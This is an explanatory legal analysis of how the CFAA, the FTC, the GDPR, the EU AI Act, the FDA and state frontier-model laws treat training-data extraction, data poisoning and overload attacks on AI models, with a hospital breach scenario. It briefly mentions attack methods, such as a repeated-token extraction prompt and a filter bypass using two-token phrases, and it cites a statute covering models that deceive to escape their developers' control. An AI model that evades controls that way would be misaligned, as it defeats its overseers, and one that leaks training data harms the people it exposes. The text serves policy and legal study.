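Researchers who test commercial models do many of the same things as attackers, and the CFAA has no exception for research. Calo and colleagues feared that a broad reading of the law would discourage outsiders from testing AI systems for security, privacy and bias. Prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue, and some companies may do so to avoid embarrassment. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive enough to deter a researcher.

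Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that enforcing terms of service through the CFAA would make systems less secure. Careful researchers may abandon a test after reading the terms, while criminals ignore them. If companies couldn't rely on the terms, they would have more reason to build technical defences. They can still sue customers for breach of contract. In March 2020, a federal court in Washington, DC, took a similar view of the CFAA, ruling that academics would not commit a crime by breaking websites' terms of service in a planned study.

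In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against people engaged in good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith. The department also said it would not charge people with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public.

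Nasr and colleagues' study of ChatGPT fits this description fairly well, since the researchers reported the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The policy applies less clearly to someone who tests a model for political bias, which isn't obviously a security flaw. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies that want to sue, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

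Attacks on models carry legal risks beyond the CFAA. Berris (2023) notes in *Cybercrime and the Law* that federal prosecutors can choose from several statutes in cases involving computers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) predicts that some future attacks on models will involve false statements, which could make researchers who study them subject to fraud law. For example, a researcher might have to pose as a doctor to test a medical chatbot. Copyright law also forbids circumventing the technical locks on protected works. It has an exception for good-faith encryption research, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add one for research on generative AI.

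The legal risk to researchers is greatest for denial-of-service experiments. Extracting a few training records from a chatbot probably impairs nothing, but deliberately slowing a commercial service for its customers is what the damage offence prohibits, and a researcher who did so would struggle to describe the test as designed to avoid harm. Researchers can avoid this risk by getting the operator's permission or by testing a copy on their own servers, as Li and colleagues did.

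## What regulators require of those who run the models

In their 2018 comparison of tricking and hacking, Calo and colleagues reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives firms a reason to take basic precautions by bringing complaints against those whose systems are too easy to compromise. If the FTC considers only break-ins, firms have less reason to protect their models from people who extract or poison the training data without breaking in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't supply this incentive, because it creates no liability for making a product with security flaws.

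The essay also warns against stretching criminal hacking law to cover tricks, and it acknowledges that "there may be a tension" between a narrow crime and a broad duty to secure. It proposes that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfairness, without deciding that tricking is hacking. The two positions are compatible because criminal law judges what the attacker did and the FTC judges what the company failed to do, so a company can be at fault for exposing records even if the person who read them committed no crime.

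Regulation matters most for training-data extraction, and for poisoning that hurts people other than the operator, such as a backdoor in a model that other firms download. When an attacker extracts a patient's record from a model, most of the harm falls on the patient, who may never find out where the leak came from. By contrast, a company whose chatbot goes down loses customers, so it has a reason to prevent outages even without regulation.

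### How the FTC judges a company's security

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives its customers if, for instance, it promises security that it doesn't provide. Under the FTC's policy statement, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

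The Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* examines the actions the FTC brought under this law between 2002 and 2024 over security flaws and outside attacks. Most ended in a consent order, usually lasting 20 years, in which the company admitted nothing but agreed to run a proper security programme.

The FTC had already acted against a company that nobody had hacked when Calo and colleagues wrote that its cases "envision hacking in the same way as the CFAA", though that description fits many of the cases. The company, GMR Transcription Services, typed up audio recordings, including doctors' notes. According to the FTC's 2014 announcement, a GMR contractor kept the transcripts as readable text on a server that required no password. A major search engine indexed them, and anyone could then find notes on children's examinations, psychiatric disorders and pregnancy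 loss. The FTC charged GMR with unfairly exposing the information, and with deception for promising that its files were "never divulged to anyone".

GMR is a close precedent for a model that reveals private records in answer to ordinary questions. In both cases, the public uses a service as intended and receives information the company should have withheld. The main difference is that any competent administrator could have corrected GMR's mistake in minutes.

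That difference matters because of how the FTC decides what is reasonable. The Atlantic Council found that the agency's complaints typically offer evidence that the company should have foreseen the problem, because experts had warned of it or attackers had already exploited it, and that a cheap fix was available. Nine complaints concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In one, the FTC pointed out that experts had been warning about such attacks since 1997 and that successful ones had been reported since 2000.

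The Atlantic Council sorts the failures into 12 groups, and none of them mentions poisoning or extraction. Several would still fit a careless developer:

- Eleven complaints faulted companies for not testing their products or networks. The complaint against TRENDnet, which made internet-connected cameras, mentioned the failure to try "invalid, unanticipated, or random data". A request to repeat one word forever is an input of that kind.
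- Ten faulted companies for keeping personal data they no longer needed. A model can't memorise records that the developer deleted before training.
- Five faulted companies for having no process to deal with outsiders' reports of flaws. A developer that ignored a report like the one Nasr and colleagues sent to OpenAI would be in a similar position.

The FTC has also changed its position as the evidence changed. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, it criticised companies for not requiring regular password changes. In 2016 it advised organisations to reconsider that practice, and it has not repeated the criticism in any later complaint.

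### Applying the unfairness test to a model

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a chatbot on old customer-service messages and opens it to the public. Some of the messages contain card numbers, which the chatbot sometimes repeats.

Card fraud is a substantial injury, and the FTC's policy statement also counts a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional distress alone doesn't normally qualify, which could be a problem for the FTC if the model leaked embarrassing messages instead. Customers couldn't have avoided the injury, because they had no way to inspect the training data. The FTC must also weigh the injury against any benefits. Removing card numbers before training costs little and makes the chatbot no worse at its job, so the FTC would have a strong case. Its case would be weaker if its only complaint were that the retailer hadn't used differential privacy, since that usually makes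 a model less accurate, and in the warfarin experiment the loss of accuracy could have killed patients.

Poisoning and overload fit the test less well. If a general-purpose chatbot becomes useless or stops responding, its users can usually switch to another, and few of them suffer a substantial injury. The failure of a model that sorts emergency calls could meet the test.

A deception case doesn't require weighing these costs. A company that tells customers its model can't reveal what they type could be liable if the model does, no matter how hard the leak was to prevent.

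### The FTC's record on AI

In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (January 2025), FTC staff wrote that they could examine whether AI tools are "prone to adversarial inputs or attacks that put personal data at risk". This is nearly what Calo and colleagues had asked for. The post also described the agency's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly marked shoppers as thieves. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it or to monitor it afterwards. The case involved no attacker, so unfairness can cover a badly tested model.

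The FTC removed the post from its website in August 2025, Gizmodo reported. The removal doesn't change the law, but the staff post was the clearest public sign that the agency was interested in these attacks. The FTC then set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reads this as a signal that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI company's conduct unfair. Such a policy would make it harder for the FTC to act when a researcher shows that a model could leak data but no one has yet been harmed.

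The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, over possible violations of consumer protection law. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The document requests are broad enough to cover extraction and poisoning, but the FTC hasn't said that it is looking into either, and the subpoenas don't establish that either company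 broke the law.

The FTC has not yet published an order based on data poisoning or training-data extraction. Its recent data-security cases follow ordinary breaches. In June 2026, for example, it finalized an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, over an intrusion that exposed the data of more than 10 million students, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

If the FTC did bring such a case, it would also have to write a workable order. LabMD, a medical testing company, had exposed a file on thousands of patients to users of a file-sharing network. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against the company. The court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair but objected, as *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* explains, that the order didn't specify which security measures the company had to take. The FTC has written more detailed orders since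 then. But Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, warned in a case against the camera company Verkada that specific instructions may become outdated over an order's 20-year term.

Machine learning makes this dilemma worse. An order written in late 2023 might have required a chatbot's operator to block prompts that repeat a single token. By January 2024, Dropbox's researchers had got past that filter by repeating two-token phrases. A more durable order would require the operator to test each new model with the best published attacks and fix the weaknesses it finds.

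The FTC's power to deter is also limited, because it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking a rule or an existing order. When a company decides how much to spend on defences, the likely consequences of a first offence are legal fees, bad publicity and two decades of audits.

### When a model counts as personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A developer might argue that a trained model is anonymous because it contains only weights. If that were right, the GDPR would cover the training files but not the model.

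The EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Authorities have to decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

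This test does not depend on a break-in, and it covers a user who finds a record by accident. According to Mondaq's summary, it takes account of membership inference and inversion attacks as well as copied text. Cost also matters, because people are more likely to use a cheap method. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which recovered text for no more than about two cents per passage, is clearly affordable.

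A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to set up a procedure for assessing the risk and to document how likely extraction is. Differential privacy with a small ε would be good evidence, provided the protected unit covers all of one person's data. A filter on the chatbot's output would be much weaker evidence, because the memorised text is still in the model.

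The opinion doesn't bind courts. But the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote it together, so a developer that ignores it takes an obvious risk.

### What counts as a breach under the GDPR

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An email sent to the wrong patient is a familiar example. Since the definition includes accidents and doesn't mention intruders, a chatbot that reveals one customer's details to another should qualify. Security is meant to keep personal data confidential, so if the design failed to do that, the developer would have a poor defence in saying that its security worked as designed and the model simply answered a question.

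Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to have security appropriate to the risk before anything goes wrong, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. Under Article 33, an organisation that learns of a breach must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Fines for violating these articles can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger incentive than a first FTC order.

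Poisoning is a breach only if it affects personal data. Adding invented documents to a training set doesn't alter anyone's record, but poisoning a model to make it leak personal data may cause an unauthorised disclosure. Under the EDPB's guidance on breach notification, a denial-of-service attack can also cause a breach by making personal data unavailable, as when a hospital has to cancel operations because it can't reach patients' records. An outage of a chatbot that helps staff search those records would be less serious if they could still open the files.

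### The AI Act's duty to resist poisoning

The EU's AI Act is the clearest answer to the 2018 complaint. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address attempts to "manipulate the training data set", which the article calls data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and "confidentiality attacks". The duty applies to the system's design, so a regulator can act before an attack occurs.

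The article doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but extracting training data is an obvious case. It doesn't mention inputs that require heavy computation or floods of requests. Those may fall under the general wording about performance if they exploit a vulnerability. An input designed to trigger endless reasoning fits that condition better than a plain DDoS attack does.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies had worried about meeting the original date without enough technical standards and guidance.

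Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. From December 2027, the start-up in Calo and colleagues' hypothetical case would therefore have to take appropriate measures in Europe against data poisoning by people like the teenagers who rated skateboarding as risk-averse. It would have this duty whether or not the teenagers had committed a crime.

Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems in themselves. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to give those models adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these providers concentrates on preventing theft of the models' weights, which is closer to conventional hacking.

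### Medical devices

Software that diagnoses or treats patients needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. Since 2023, a company seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet has had to provide a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. As with the AI Act, these duties apply before any incident occurs.

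In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists data poisoning, model inversion and data leakage among the threats a manufacturer should consider. The draft isn't binding, but it indicates what reviewers are likely to ask. If a device's model stays fixed after approval, an attacker can poison it only through data collected before approval, so the review before approval is a good time to check for poisoning.

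The FDA's incident reporting requirements depend on physical harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again. This would cover a poisoned model that recommends dangerous doses, but not a model that gives correct doses and reveals patients' names.

### California and New York

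Two American states have passed laws specifically about frontier models, which California's SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute defines four kinds of incident:

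1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to create. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
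4. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Extracting a million people's phone numbers from a chatbot doesn't fit any of these definitions, and neither does an overload that stops the service for a week. Poisoning changes a model's weights when the developer trains on the bad data, so a lawyer could call it an unauthorised modification, but the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt or one of the other definitions applied. Even stealing the weights, which is clearly an intrusion, is not reportable under the first definition unless it leads to death or injury.

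New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's definitions but gives large developers only 72 hours to report incidents. These laws deal with disasters, so they add little to the incentives that concerned Calo and colleagues.

### The rules side by side

The table includes US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which apply to most hospitals.

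| Rule | What triggers the duty | Extraction | Poisoning | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, unfairness | Actual or likely harm; exposure can be enough | Probably; no order yet | If it harms consumers; no order yet | Rarely |
| GDPR, Article 32 | No incident needed | Yes, for personal data | If it puts personal data at risk | If it makes personal data unavailable |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Exposure, alteration or loss of personal data | Yes | Only if it has one of those effects | If loss of access puts people at risk |
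| AI Act, Article 15(5), from December 2027 | No incident needed | Yes, as a confidentiality attack | Yes, by name | Not named; possibly |
| HIPAA breach notification | Exposure of patients' information | Yes | Only if the model then leaks | No |
| FDA approval | No incident needed | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | As part of general security |
| FDA incident reports | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | No | If it endangers patients | If it endangers patients |
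| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | No | Only with such harm | Only with such harm |

None of these rules generally requires an intrusion before a duty applies. The closest is SB 53's item on access to model weights, which also requires an injury. The 2018 worry that firms would escape responsibility because nobody broke in is therefore mostly wrong about the extraction of personal data, at least as the rules are written. The worry is more justified for poisoning in the United States, where the FDA's draft guidance is the only entry that mentions poisoning.

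### A hospital model that reveals patient records

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on discharge notes and puts it on its website to answer questions about recovery. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a visitor reports that the model answered a question about knee surgery with another patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

The hospital first has to find out whether the record is real, because models also generate convincing but false details. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, staff match the text to a patient's file. They search the logs and find that the model has revealed details of 620 patients, all living in the same state, to people who asked ordinary questions.

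If the hospital is in the United States, HIPAA treats a disclosure that its privacy rules don't permit as a breach, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Here strangers read diagnoses on their screens, so the hospital would struggle to show this, even though the strangers had permission to use the chatbot.

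The deadline runs from the day the hospital discovered the breach, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The cautious choice is Monday, when the complaint arrived. Under the GDPR, an organisation becomes aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. The hospital reached that point on Tuesday morning.

| Location | Who the hospital must tell | Latest time |
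|---|---|---|
| United States | The 620 patients | 30 April 2027 |
| United States | The federal health department | 30 April 2027 |
| United States | Prominent news media in the state | 30 April 2027 |
| California, in addition | The patients and the state's public health department | 22 March 2027 |
| European Union | The data protection authority | 10 a.m. on Friday, 5 March 2027 |
| European Union | Patients at high risk | Without undue delay |

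The American dates are outer limits, and the hospital is supposed to act without unreasonable delay. If the logs had shown only 40 patients, it would still have to tell each of them by 30 April, but it wouldn't have to inform the media and could report to the federal health department as late as 29 February 2028. The GDPR has no threshold based on the number of patients. A European hospital can send the authority what it knows by Friday and add the rest later. It would almost certainly have to tell the patients too, because diagnoses are sensitive.

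If an outside company runs the model for the hospital, it has to tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay under the GDPR, and within 60 days at most under HIPAA. The FDA has nothing to examine if the model isn't a medical device. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply either, because the hospital hasn't developed a frontier model and nobody has died or been injured. The FTC has limited power over non-profit hospitals but could investigate a commercial supplier, as it did with GMR.

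Patients whose records the model could reveal but hasn't yet are a harder problem. Suppose the training data covered 50,000 people. After an intrusion into the database, the hospital would usually have to assume that the thief took everything within reach. After a leak through queries, it can notify only the 620 people whose records came out, but it needs complete logs to identify them. If it had also published the model's weights, anyone could have extracted records on their own computer without appearing in those logs.

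Notification rules work even less well for membership inference. The logs would contain only ordinary-looking requests, because the inference takes place on the attacker's computer. Even if an attacker learned a patient's diagnosis from a hospital's model this way, the hospital would have no reason to notify the patient.

### Whether a firm can be blamed when no full defence exists

Developers can object that regulators should not punish them for lacking a defence that nobody has invented. No filter reliably removes every poisoned document from trillions of tokens, and no method lets a large model learn rare facts without any risk that it will repeat them. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues supports part of this objection by describing the limitations of available defences. For example, it warns that well-resourced attackers can evade query limits and the detection of suspicious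 queries.

In a statement marking its 50th data-security settlement, the FTC (2014) said that it does not require perfect security and that a breach alone does not prove a violation. It judges a company's measures by the sensitivity and volume of its data, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of the available tools. Article 32 of the GDPR also takes cost and the state of the art into account, and the AI Act requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate". A regulator would ask whether the company took the precautions that were known and affordable at the time.

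The NIST taxonomy covers precautions such as cleaning training data, training methods that tolerate some bad examples, and differential privacy. In May 2025, American security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which warns about expired web domains in large datasets. It recommends checksums, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, calls for limits on how quickly customers can query a model. It also advises developers to check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public training data.

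This guidance helps establish what a company should have foreseen. The FTC has used experts' public warnings for this purpose since its early SQL injection cases, and official advice from several governments is more prominent than most such warnings. By 2026, a developer would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about extraction or poisoning.

What a regulator could fairly expect depends on the attack. Removing duplicates and unneeded personal details, testing with published extraction methods and capping the length of answers are cheap compared with training a large model. Checksums have a less obvious drawback, because they also reject many harmless images. A developer that missed 250 fluent documents hidden in a web crawl would have a good defence, though a weaker one if it had kept no clean earlier version to go back to.

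The objection is weaker still for private records, because the operator chooses whether to train on them. The hospital could have left names and dates of birth out of the training data, or kept the notes out of training altogether and let the model look up only the records the user is entitled to see. If it couldn't make a public model safe, it could have restricted the model to staff. The lack of a perfect defence is a reason to take one of these options, and ignoring them all would count for little in the hospital's favour when the FTC compares harm with benefits.
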